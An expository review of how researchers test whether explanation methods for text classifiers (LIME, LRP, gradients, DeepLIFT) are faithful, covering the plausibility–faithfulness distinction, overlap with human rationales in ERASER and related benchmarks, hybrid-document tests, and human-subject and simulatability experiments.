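# Testing whether explanations of text models are faithful: the limits of human judgement and heatmaps, and the automated alternatives

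## What a faithful explanation is, and why it is hard to check

An explanation of a machine learning model is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model relied on for its output. These models are mostly neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long chain of arithmetic over millions or billions of learned numbers. An engineer can't tell from reading those numbers why a network classified one review as positive and another as negative. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a model and an input and return something a person can read. But for an ordinary network, nobody has a direct way to check whether the resulting explanation is true of the model.

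### A classifier and three kinds of explanation

Much of the early work on this question concerns text classifiers, which assign each text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels reviews positive or negative. A text classifier converts each word into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the word), passes the embeddings through several layers of a neural network, and produces a score for each label. It then turns the scores into probabilities and predicts the most probable label.

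An explanation of a prediction can take several forms. Relevance scores give each word a number for its share in the prediction. For example, if the review "great food" has the label positive, a method might score "great" above "food" (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*). A heatmap is a text with its words coloured by their scores. A rationale is a set of words given as the reason, without numbers; researchers often obtain one by taking the few words with the highest relevance scores. A rule links a pattern to a label, such as "if 'dull' occurs and 'not dull' does not, the review is negative". Scores and rationales normally explain one prediction at a time, while a list of rules can describe how the model treats a whole collection of texts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied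 Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also discusses explanations in ordinary sentences and chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

### How explanation methods compute relevance scores

Gradient methods measure how much the score for a label would change if a word's embedding changed by a tiny amount. That rate of change is the gradient. An embedding may hold 300 numbers, in which case the gradient holds 300 as well, and the method has to reduce them to a single score for the word. One common way is to multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products:

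$$\phi(t,k) = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}$$

Here φ(t, k) is the relevance of the word at position t for label k, **e**ₜ is that word's embedding, and sₖ is the network's score for the label. The gradient is multiplied by the embedding because a gradient alone measures how responsive the output is to an input rather than how much the input contributed. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An input of 50 with a weight of 0.1 adds 5 to the output, while an input of 1 with a weight of 2 adds only 2, even though its gradient is twenty times as large.

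Relevance propagation passes the label's score back from the output through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score itself, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference between that score and the score for a neutral baseline, such as an input whose embeddings are all zero.

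Perturbation methods alter the text and record how the output changes. The simplest deletes one word at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes several thousand altered copies of the text, runs the classifier on each and fits a linear model to the results. A word's weight in the linear model is its relevance score.

These methods can contradict one another about the same prediction by the same model. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) shows the output of several methods for a lukewarm Amazon review of a kitchen tool, which a classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.514. LIME ranked "not" among the three words that counted most against the label, while LRP ranked it among the three that counted most in the label's favour. A user who wants to know how "not" affected the prediction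 therefore has to decide which method to believe, if either.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process or, more cautiously, what the model relied on. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

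Suppose that nearly all the positive restaurant reviews on a website came from Leeds, and that a classifier trained on the site's reviews learnt to use only the name of the town. Given "A lovely meal in Leeds", it predicts positive. A faithful explanation would mark "Leeds", though this would look like a malfunction. Almost any reader would be satisfied with an explanation that marks "lovely", even though that word played no part in the prediction.

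Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked people which words matter to them and presented their answers as the explanation, that explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An odd-looking explanation is therefore ambiguous. If a method reports that a sentiment classifier depended on "the" and "a", we can't tell from the explanation alone whether the classifier really depends on them, through some accident of the training data, or the method got the classifier wrong.

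The difference matters when people treat an explanation as evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting. An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, described by Lyu and colleagues, shows how such an explanation could arise from attention weights, which are numbers inside some networks that many people read as signs of importance. Pruthi's team trained a model that predicts people's occupations to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she", but the model still used those words. Anyone who inspected the weights would have concluded that the model had no gender bias. Faithfulness is also a legal question for lenders, because a creditor in the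 United States who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the rules require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

### The missing answer key

A researcher can evaluate a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels. Evaluating an explanation the same way would require a list of what the network relied on, and anyone who had that list would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations for a method to learn from. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, and that human judgements measure plausibility instead. They would also keep the task's correct labels out of the evaluation, because a faithful explanation has to report the causes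 of wrong predictions too, and a test that relies on the correct labels builds in an assumption about what the model should have done.

This seems right for a network trained on ordinary data. It does not apply when an experimenter builds the data, or the network itself, so that what the explanation should show is known beforehand. Some of the most informative tests work this way.

"Relied on" also has no agreed formal meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests depend on three assumptions, mostly unstated, and none of them is safe. The first is that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reply that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list through different steps. The second is that a model which treats two similar inputs alike must have reasoned alike about them. Lyu and colleagues point out that an image classifier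 could recognise one cat by the shape of its body and a nearly identical cat by its ears. The third, which underlies most uses of heatmaps, is that each word contributes independently of the others. The phrase "not bad" casts doubt on this, because "not" changes what "bad" contributes.

Since the general idea leaves so much open, two reasonable measures of faithfulness can give opposite verdicts. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's probability when the words selected by the explanation are gone, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, and lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues show that each can prefer the explanation that the other ranks lower. An invented case makes it easy to see how. Let a classifier give the review "Great, not bad" a probability of 0.9 for positive, and let one explanation select "great" and a rival select "not":

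| Selected word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of the word alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "Great, bad", which confuses the classifier. "Great" is much better by sufficiency, because it produces the prediction on its own. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needed a word, while sufficiency tests whether the word was enough for it, so the disagreement is not a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice between the two measures must depend on how the explanation will be used.

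Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a matter of yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. They call on the field to develop measures of degree, which would let users judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of text, but they do not supply such measures themselves.

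Every evaluation uses a substitute for the missing answer key. The substitute may be a list of words that people marked as important, how well people do when they work with the explanation, the change in the output after a deletion, the part of a document where the evidence should be, or a rule that the experimenter planted in advance.

### Evaluations with and without people

The usual way to sort these substitutes comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which divides evaluations by the role people play in them.

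| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts at their real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanations at hand |
| Human-grounded | Lay people at a simplified task | A participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program scores explanations by a formal criterion, such as how few features they use |

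The evaluations in the table get cheaper from top to bottom. An experiment with working doctors gives strong evidence that a system helps doctors, but it takes time and money, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that NLP researchers rarely attempt one. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find. Using a program instead of participants is cheaper still, but the researcher has to choose the formal criterion, and Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which criteria suit which applications.

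Doshi-Velez and Kim were writing about interpretability, which they define as the ability to present something in terms a person can understand, so people were the final authority in their scheme. They thought functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate for kinds of model that had already been validated, for instance in experiments with people. NLP researchers kept the term but changed its meaning. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a functionally-grounded evaluation checks how well the explanation reflects the model. But if people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, experiments with people cannot validate an automatic measure of faithfulness either.

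An unfaithful explanation can still help people make better decisions, so measuring their decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and their performance improves, although the colours are unrelated to what the model relied on. The example is contrived, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect. Sun treats this kind of usefulness as a separate property, utility, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

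### Who raised which objection

Three papers from 2018 to 2020 addressed different parts of the problem, and the last cites the other two in a way that can mislead. Poerner and colleagues objected to using human judgement as the standard because human labour is expensive, which keeps benchmarks small and narrow. More importantly, they argued, a good explanation should reflect what the classifier attends to, not what people attend to. They designed two automatic tests that need no human annotation, one using hybrid documents and the other subject-verb agreement, and classed their approach as functionally-grounded. They also criticised an existing automatic test, word deletion, because it gives the model broken sentences. They admitted that their own tests have an imperfect ground truth, since the evidence is not always where the test assumes, so the absolute accuracies should be read with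 caution, although they thought comparisons between methods were still valid.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead designed three tasks for people. They also doubted the value of comparing explanations with words that people had marked, but for a different reason. A mismatch may come from a flawed explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. In their review of earlier evaluations, they observe that automatic tests involve no people, but they do not argue that these tests fail. They even describe the tests of Poerner and colleagues as checking whether a method points to the "(known) root cause" of a prediction, which is more than Poerner and colleagues claimed.

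Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, cite both papers for "existing limitations with automated explanation evaluation". This is a loose summary of either paper, since one set out to build automatic tests and the other to build tasks for people. Later they credit the papers more exactly, citing Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni for the general remark that evaluation is a big challenge, and Poerner and colleagues for the argument that a model can learn correct patterns which people find counter-intuitive. Sushil and colleagues themselves add that human evaluation is infeasible in complex domains such as healthcare. They also object that heatmaps give only a qualitative view, which soon becomes complicated as the number of features grows, and that relevance scores carry no information about how words combine. To address these problems,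 they labelled a set of clinical documents by an explicit rule, so that an explanation method had a known rule to recover.

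## Comparing explanations with words that people marked

The words that people think justify a label are the closest thing to an answer key that researchers can easily collect. Annotators read a text, see its correct label and mark the words that support the label. An explanation method then selects words in the same text, or gives every word a relevance score, and a program measures how well the result overlaps with the annotators' marks. The annotators never see a model or its explanations, so their marks can be reused for any number of methods and models, but contain no information about what any model relied on.

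### Two collections of marked texts

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, used posts from the medicine (sci.med) and electronics (sci.electronics) groups in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from twenty online discussion groups. They had two physicians and two electrical engineers mark 100 posts from each group, telling them to highlight words whose removal would leave a reader unable to recognise the topic. They considered asking people to comment on existing explanations instead, but seeing an explanation might bias the reviewers, and their comments would apply only to that explanation.

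DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven existing datasets into a larger benchmark, all with rationales marked by people. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts and working out from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect. The average text has 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one dataset and 4,761 in another. For six of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. This is substantial agreement, but even a careful person's rationales would not fully match those of the other annotators.

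The marks also depend on what the annotators were told to do. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was "neither", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A classifier can use both sentences, and if it does, a faithful explanation would lose points for including words from the first. In several of the datasets, annotators had also marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a method could lose points for finding a sentence that supported the label but was left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete marks for some of the test texts to reduce this problem.

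### Scoring the overlap

Take the positive review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and moving". Suppose annotators marked the phrase "acting is superb and moving", while an explanation method selected "but", "superb" and "moving". Two of the method's three words are among the annotators' five. Its precision is therefore 2/3 and its recall is 2/5. The token F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{5}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{5}} = 0.5$$

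Suppose the classifier did use "but", because reviewers in its training data tended to put their final verdict after that word. If the method dropped "but" from its explanation, precision would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.57, even though the explanation would now leave out a word that the classifier relied on.

Another common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words that both the method and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. Here it is 2/6. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to continuous passages and count a match only when the IoU is above 0.5. The method's three words are separate one-word passages, each with an IoU of at most 1/5 with the annotators' phrase, so the explanation gets an IoU F1 of zero. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which deals with hate speech detection, uses the name IoU-F1 for a different formula, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), applied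 to the whole set of selected words. That formula gives 0.5 for our review, the same as token F1. Scores with the same name are therefore not always comparable across papers.

For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A program ranks the words from highest score to lowest and computes precision and recall at each point down the list. The area is close to 1 when the words people marked come first. Random scores do better on texts where people marked a larger share of the words, with an AUPRC of 0.594 on ERASER's short commonsense questions but only 0.014 on its medical articles. LIME scored 0.544 on the commonsense questions, which is worse than random.

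### What a mismatch can mean

Poerner and colleagues objected to this procedure on principle and because of its cost. The cost objection was fair for their benchmark of 188 posts on two topics, but it is weaker now. ERASER includes e-SNLI test data with marks from three annotators on more than 9,800 sentence pairs, and DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier findings that, for some tasks, asking annotators to justify their labels takes little extra effort. Expert annotation remains expensive. For instance, DeYoung and colleagues hired doctors to mark the medical articles but did not pay for a second set of marks to check agreement.

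More annotation would not answer the objection in principle that people and classifiers may attend to different words. Poerner and colleagues illustrate it with a sci.electronics post in which Joel Kolstad asks whether radio frequencies can be used to measure distance. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups corpus, 11 of them in sci.electronics posts, so a classifier trained on the corpus would probably learn to treat it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant. The human annotator did not, and had no reason to. An overlap score would count the mismatch as an error by LRP.

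The example shows that the score could be wrong, but it doesn't prove that this classifier used the name. The direct evidence that it did is LRP's own output, which we are trying to check. Replacing "Kolstad" with another surname and running the classifier again would be a more independent test.

A low score is hard to interpret because the mismatch could have any of the three causes that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list: a poor explanation, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. In their own demonstration, for example, Mohseni and Ragan asked ten people to outline the most important parts of 100 photographs and compared the outlines with the regions that LIME highlighted for an image classifier. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision to mean that LIME had highlighted irrelevant regions, such as patches outside the cat.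 But if the classifier had learnt to recognise cats partly by their surroundings, LIME would have been right to highlight those patches.

Researchers can partly deal with the inaccurate model by keeping only the texts that it classified correctly, as Poerner and colleagues did. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the same filter and says it ensures that "we explain true decision-making rather than error patterns". An online catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI repeats the advice to require a confident prediction as well. But the filter keeps texts that the model classified correctly for different reasons than a person would. For example, a classifier that relied on "Kolstad" would have classified Kolstad's post correctly, so the post would stay in the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, identifies the underlying assumption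 that a model with accurate predictions must be using the intended reasons. The filter also discards the model's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained.

ERASER contains some direct evidence that overlap and faithfulness can vary separately. One of its models has two parts. The first selects words from the text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so DeYoung and colleagues regard the resulting rationales as faithful by construction. They trained one version with human rationales and another with labels alone. On e-SNLI, the two versions classified about equally well, with scores of 0.917 and 0.903, but token F1 was 0.692 for the version trained with human rationales and 0.379 for the other. If both sets of rationales are faithful, the gap in token F1 can only reflect how closely each version's choice of words resembled a person's. However, the rationales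 show only which words the second part received, not why the first part chose them.

An explanation can also match human marks better but do worse on a test of faithfulness. For a film-review classifier that was right about 97% of the time, attention weights matched human marks best, with an AUPRC of 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's probability by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the words with the highest attention weights. DeYoung and colleagues read this pattern, which recurs on several of their datasets, as a sign that attention gives plausible but unfaithful explanations. The deletion test has problems of its own, so this is weaker evidence than the two-part models provide. The two measures don't always conflict, as LIME did best on both for e-SNLI.

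### The same methods on two tests

Poerner and colleagues used Mohseni and Ragan's posts alongside their own hybrid-document test. In the hybrid-document test, a method got a hit if its highest-scored word was in a part of the document where evidence for the predicted label should be. On the human-marked posts, a method got a hit if its highest-scored word was on the annotator's list. They discarded the 20% to 27% of posts that their networks misclassified, which left 137 to 150. Both tests used networks trained on the same corpus.

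Several methods did well on both tests, but others did far worse on the human-marked posts, at least on some networks. These included cell decomposition and the black-box version of LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. LIME uses altered copies of the text, whereas LIMSSE uses runs of one to six words cut from it. The black-box version uses only the label that the classifier assigns to each run, while another version uses the numerical score. Cell decomposition applies to recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running memory of it. It credits each word with what it added to the part of the memory that remains at the end.

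| Method | Network | Hits on hybrid documents | Hits on human-marked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE using scores | all five tested | 0.83–0.89 | 0.76–0.85 |
| LRP | all five tested | 0.79–0.89 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Black-box LIMSSE | all five tested | 0.78–0.84 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Cell decomposition | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Cell decomposition | Quasi-LSTM | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Cell decomposition | Quasi-GRU | 0.79 | 0.36 |
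| Random choice | all five tested | 0.19–0.22 | 0.06–0.09 |

With about 140 posts, chance alone could move a score by around eight percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the large falls. The random scores show that the human-marked test is also harder in general, since the annotator's list is a smaller target than a whole document fragment. But this extra difficulty doesn't explain why LRP's score fell by at most 11 points on any network while black-box LIMSSE's fell by at least 25 on every one.

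A method could score lower on the human-marked test than on the hybrid documents because its top word tends to be next to the real evidence. Such a word would usually still be in the right part of a hybrid document, but it would not be on the annotator's list, and the penalty would be correct. The score could also be lower because the top word is one like "Kolstad", which the classifier used but no annotator marked, and then the penalty would be a mistake. The two hit rates are the same in either case, so we cannot tell from the difference between them which test to believe. The documents differ as well, since a hybrid document joins ten shuffled sentences from a corpus with twenty topics, while the human-marked posts are intact and cover two topics.

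The design of the networks provides further evidence about cell decomposition. A Quasi-LSTM or Quasi-GRU computes each update to its memory from a window of several words (five in these experiments), and cell decomposition can credit the wrong word in that window. Poerner and colleagues think this probably explains the large drop. If they are right, comparison with the human-marked posts revealed a real fault that their own test was too coarse to detect.

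They give no comparable explanation for black-box LIMSSE. Imprecision seems the more likely cause here too, because the top word chosen by LRP and by score-based LIMSSE was on the annotator's list in roughly three-quarters or more of the posts. Neither method had access to the annotators' marks, and few words were marked, so such frequent matches would be odd unless the networks gave those words special weight. This is only suggestive, since a method that happened to favour rare technical terms would also do well on posts about electronics and medicine.

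### What the scores can be used for

Overlap with human marks is a reasonable measure of plausibility, which matters when people have to read the explanations. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measure this overlap as one of five properties of each explanation method. They assume that users will find explanations with high agreement easier to understand, but add that high agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions. Their results support this distinction, because high scores on their deletion-based measure of faithfulness did not reliably go with high human agreement, or the reverse.

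Low overlap can also be a useful warning. Someone who wanted to run the newsgroup classifier on posts by new authors would want to know if it depended on a surname. The mismatch would give them a reason to investigate, but they would need another test to tell whether the classifier or the explanation was at fault.

Overlap with the marked words is evidence of faithfulness only if we know independently that the model uses those words. DFKI's catalogue makes a similar distinction. If a dataset is generated so that each label has only one valid reason, comparing an explanation with that reason can test whether the explanation reflects the model. But when the reasons come from human judgement, the comparison tests plausibility, because the model may have learnt a spurious correlation or found a valid reason that the annotators missed.

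Recent papers often report plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists overlap under plausibility and deletion scores under faithfulness. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also separates them and says that a model should ideally do well on both. That is a reasonable demand on a model, which could be trained to use the words that people would use. It is less reasonable for an explanation method, because an accurate explanation of a classifier that relies on surnames won't match the words that annotators marked. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) calls strong overlap a good indicator of "sensible rationales", which is true if "sensible" means that they make sense to people.

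Mihaila goes further and uses human marks to train the explanation method. The method, ExpNet, is a small network that uses attention weights from BERT, a language model often used to build classifiers, to predict which words people would mark. Mihaila tested it on three tasks, training it on the other two each time. Its token F1 scores were between 0.40 and 0.47, while the best of the established methods scored between 0.35 and 0.40. Mihaila describes the goal as learning which words are important for BERT's decisions, and argues that plausibility is a "more principled" standard than deletion tests, which use unnatural texts as input and have no ground truth to validate them.

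Deletion tests do have those weaknesses, but that doesn't make agreement with people evidence about BERT. High overlap was informative for LRP because LRP had never seen the annotators' marks. ExpNet was trained on such marks, so its high overlap may show only that it learnt what people tend to mark. If BERT had relied on a surname, training would have made ExpNet less likely to highlight it.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) warns that human annotations often reflect "cognitive priors rather than true model mechanics". It extends the overlap procedure to longer generated answers, where the task is to identify which sentences of a prompt led to the answer. No standard set of human marks exists for this task. The paper instead compares explanations with the sentences that other large language models choose, on the grounds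 that these models generate text in a similar way to the model under study. It rightly calls the result plausibility, because another model's choice is still a judgement about the text, and generating text in a similar way does not guarantee that it can identify what the first model used.

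## People set to work with explanations

Instead of collecting marked words in advance, a researcher can give people an explanation and measure how well they do a task with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed three such tasks, one for each of three uses of an explanation: to find out how a model behaves, to justify a prediction, and to help a person check a prediction that the model is unsure about. Participants answered questions that had right and wrong answers, rather than rating the explanations, and each explanation method gained or lost points based on those answers.

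### Three tasks

| Task | What the participant sees | What the participant decides | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text, the class that two classifiers both predicted for it, and the top three fragments for each classifier, highlighted | Which classifier is more reasonable | The classifier with the better test results |
| 2 | The top three fragments, without the text | The class of the text they came from | The class that the classifier predicted |
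| 3 | The predicted class, the probabilities, three fragments for the prediction and three against it, without the text | The true class of the text | The true class |

The method gained 1 point for a right answer if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and lost the same amounts for a wrong answer. Tasks 1 and 2 also had a "no preference" option, which scored 0. Task 3 had no such option, because a participant who found the fragments useless could still use the probabilities to answer.

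The texts were Amazon product reviews, labelled positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers from arXiv, labelled computer science, mathematics or physics. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect telling phrases of two, three or four words. The main networks had F1 scores of 0.90 on the reviews and 0.94 on the abstracts. For task 1, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also needed a worse network for each dataset. They trained the worse review network for one pass through the data instead of eight (F1 0.81), and the worse abstract network only on abstracts from one narrow field per class, such as quantum physics for physics (F1 0.85). Task 2 used predictions with a probability above 0.9, and task 3 used predictions with a probability below 0.7.

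They compared nine methods. LIME selects single words, while LRP and DeepLIFT each had a version that selects words and one that selects phrases. Two baselines picked words or phrases at random. The other two methods, both new, select phrases. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to estimate how much each phrase that the network detected contributed to the predicted class. The decision-tree method trains a tree of yes-or-no questions to imitate the last layers of the network, then reports the phrases that determined the path through the tree.

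Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, which made 900 questions for the nine methods. For Amazon, 367 crowd workers answered the questions, three to each question. For arXiv, 121 graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering answered them, one to each question.

### What the participants managed

| Method | Task 1, Amazon | Task 1, arXiv | Task 2, Amazon | Task 2, arXiv | Task 3, Amazon | Task 3, arXiv |
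|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
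| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

In task 1, the explanations did not help the crowd workers spot the worse Amazon network. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score, but no method scored significantly lower, not even random highlighting. Agreement between the workers was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.05. The arXiv results were slightly better. When both networks had classified an abstract correctly, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22, but no method stood out when both networks were wrong.

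Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noticed that when two explanations were of similar quality, participants preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. This hurt the decision-tree method, because the tree for the better network often depended on only a few phrases and so returned fewer fragments. Some participants also said they marked down fragments with odd boundaries, such as one at the join between two sentences.

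In Task 2, LIME scored about 0.7 on both datasets, while random words scored under 0.1. LIME still scored 0.64 on the texts that the classifier got wrong in each dataset. The word version of LRP scored 0.26 on correctly classified Amazon reviews and −0.01 on misclassified ones. Phrases had an advantage over single words regardless of how a method chose them. On arXiv, random phrases beat the words that LRP and DeepLIFT ranked highest, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing those words in context.

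The averages in task 3 are close to zero because half the reviews were misclassified, and the negative scores on those reviews offset the positive scores on the rest. On Amazon reviews, every method scored between 0.47 and 0.60 when the classification was correct and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong. Random words scored 0.53 and −0.43, so participants probably mostly went along with the predicted class on the screen, whatever fragments they saw.

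### What each task rewards

An explanation method could ignore everything about the classifier except its predicted label. It would count words in labelled reviews to find which are typical of positive reviews and which of negative ones. To explain a prediction, it would return the three words in the text that are most typical of the predicted label. Given the review "Excellent sound, but the strap broke and the refund was slow" and the prediction "negative", it might return "broke", "refund" and "slow". A participant in task 2 would guess "negative", and the method would gain a point.

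The method would return the same three words even if the classifier had really relied on "strap", or on the length of the review. If the classifier had instead labelled the review positive, the method would have returned "excellent" and probably gained a point for that too. It could therefore do well even on misclassified texts, as long as they contained a few words typical of the wrong label. A faithful method that returned "strap" would lose points. A high score in task 2 therefore doesn't prove that a method is faithful, although LIME may have earned its score by describing the network correctly.

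The experiment did not include this imaginary method, but two results suggest that it would have scored well. The decision-tree method classifies a phrase as evidence for or against a class based partly on which class the matching feature is associated with across the whole training set. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give this as a reason for its good results in task 2, where it scored 0.64 on Amazon. *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes a closely related test in which two annotators guessed labels from a shuffled cloud of selected words. Their accuracy was about the same whether the words came from methods that use a classifier or from rationales that people had written without one.

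The imaginary method would fail task 1. Both networks always predict the same class in that task, so the method would highlight the same words for both, and the participant would have no basis for choosing between them. A method can score above zero only if its explanations depend on more than the text and the label. But task 1 also assumes that the better network relies on more sensible-looking words, and an accurate network may rely on odd ones, such as a surname. This makes the failure on Amazon hard to interpret. The methods may have failed to show a real difference between the networks, or the briefly trained network may have used much the same words as the other but weighted them badly, in which case faithful highlights would look alike.

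Task 3 rewards fragments that reveal what the text is about. For one computer science abstract from arXiv, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science only 0.07. As evidence for physics, LRP returned machine learning phrases, including "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". The participant recognised them and confidently chose computer science, which earned LRP a full point. If the network did rely on those phrases, LRP had exposed its mistake, but LRP would have earned the same point even if it had misidentified what the network relied on.

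Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni do not present any of these scores as a measure of faithfulness. They call LIME "the most class discriminative method", which fairly describes what task 2 measures.

### Predicting what the model will do

People can also use an explanation to predict the model's output. A model is simulatable to the degree that they can do this. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The difference in the person's accuracy with and without the explanation measures how much the explanation helped.

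This comes closer to testing faithfulness because the right answer is whatever the model does, including its mistakes. The model's reasons are not known, but anyone with access to the model can run it and record its outputs. Suppose the restaurant classifier that relies only on the name of the town labels "A lovely meal in Leeds" positive, and a person has to predict its label for "A lovely meal in York". If the explanation marks "Leeds", the person can see that the label may change. If it marks "lovely", the person will probably expect the label to stay the same, and will be wrong if it changes.

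An unfaithful explanation can still lead to good predictions. If all the Leeds restaurants in the test also served curry and no others did, an explanation that marked "curry" would help people predict as well as one that marked "Leeds". A faithful explanation can also fail to help, because the reader may not know how the marked words affect the model's output or may misread the highlighting.

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran a forward test in which several hundred crowd workers guessed how a neural network had classified texts. The texts were film reviews or newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, with 10 or 20 words highlighted. The instructions warned workers that the network could be wrong, and the sample included many of its mistakes. With random highlights, workers guessed correctly for 52% of the reviews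 and 62% of the posts. When the highlights marked the words whose deletion most reduced the network's probability, these figures rose to 87% and 74%. Gradients and LIME gave similar results.

The misclassified texts are the most informative, since workers who just label the text themselves will get the network's output wrong. For positive reviews that the network had called negative, workers' accuracy was 36% with ten random highlights and 78% with the deletion-based ones. When Nguyen took some good explanations and replaced eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones, accuracy on correctly classified positive reviews fell from 94% to 74%. Workers' accuracy correlated only moderately with automatic measures based on deleting words, and it was higher when the network was more confident.

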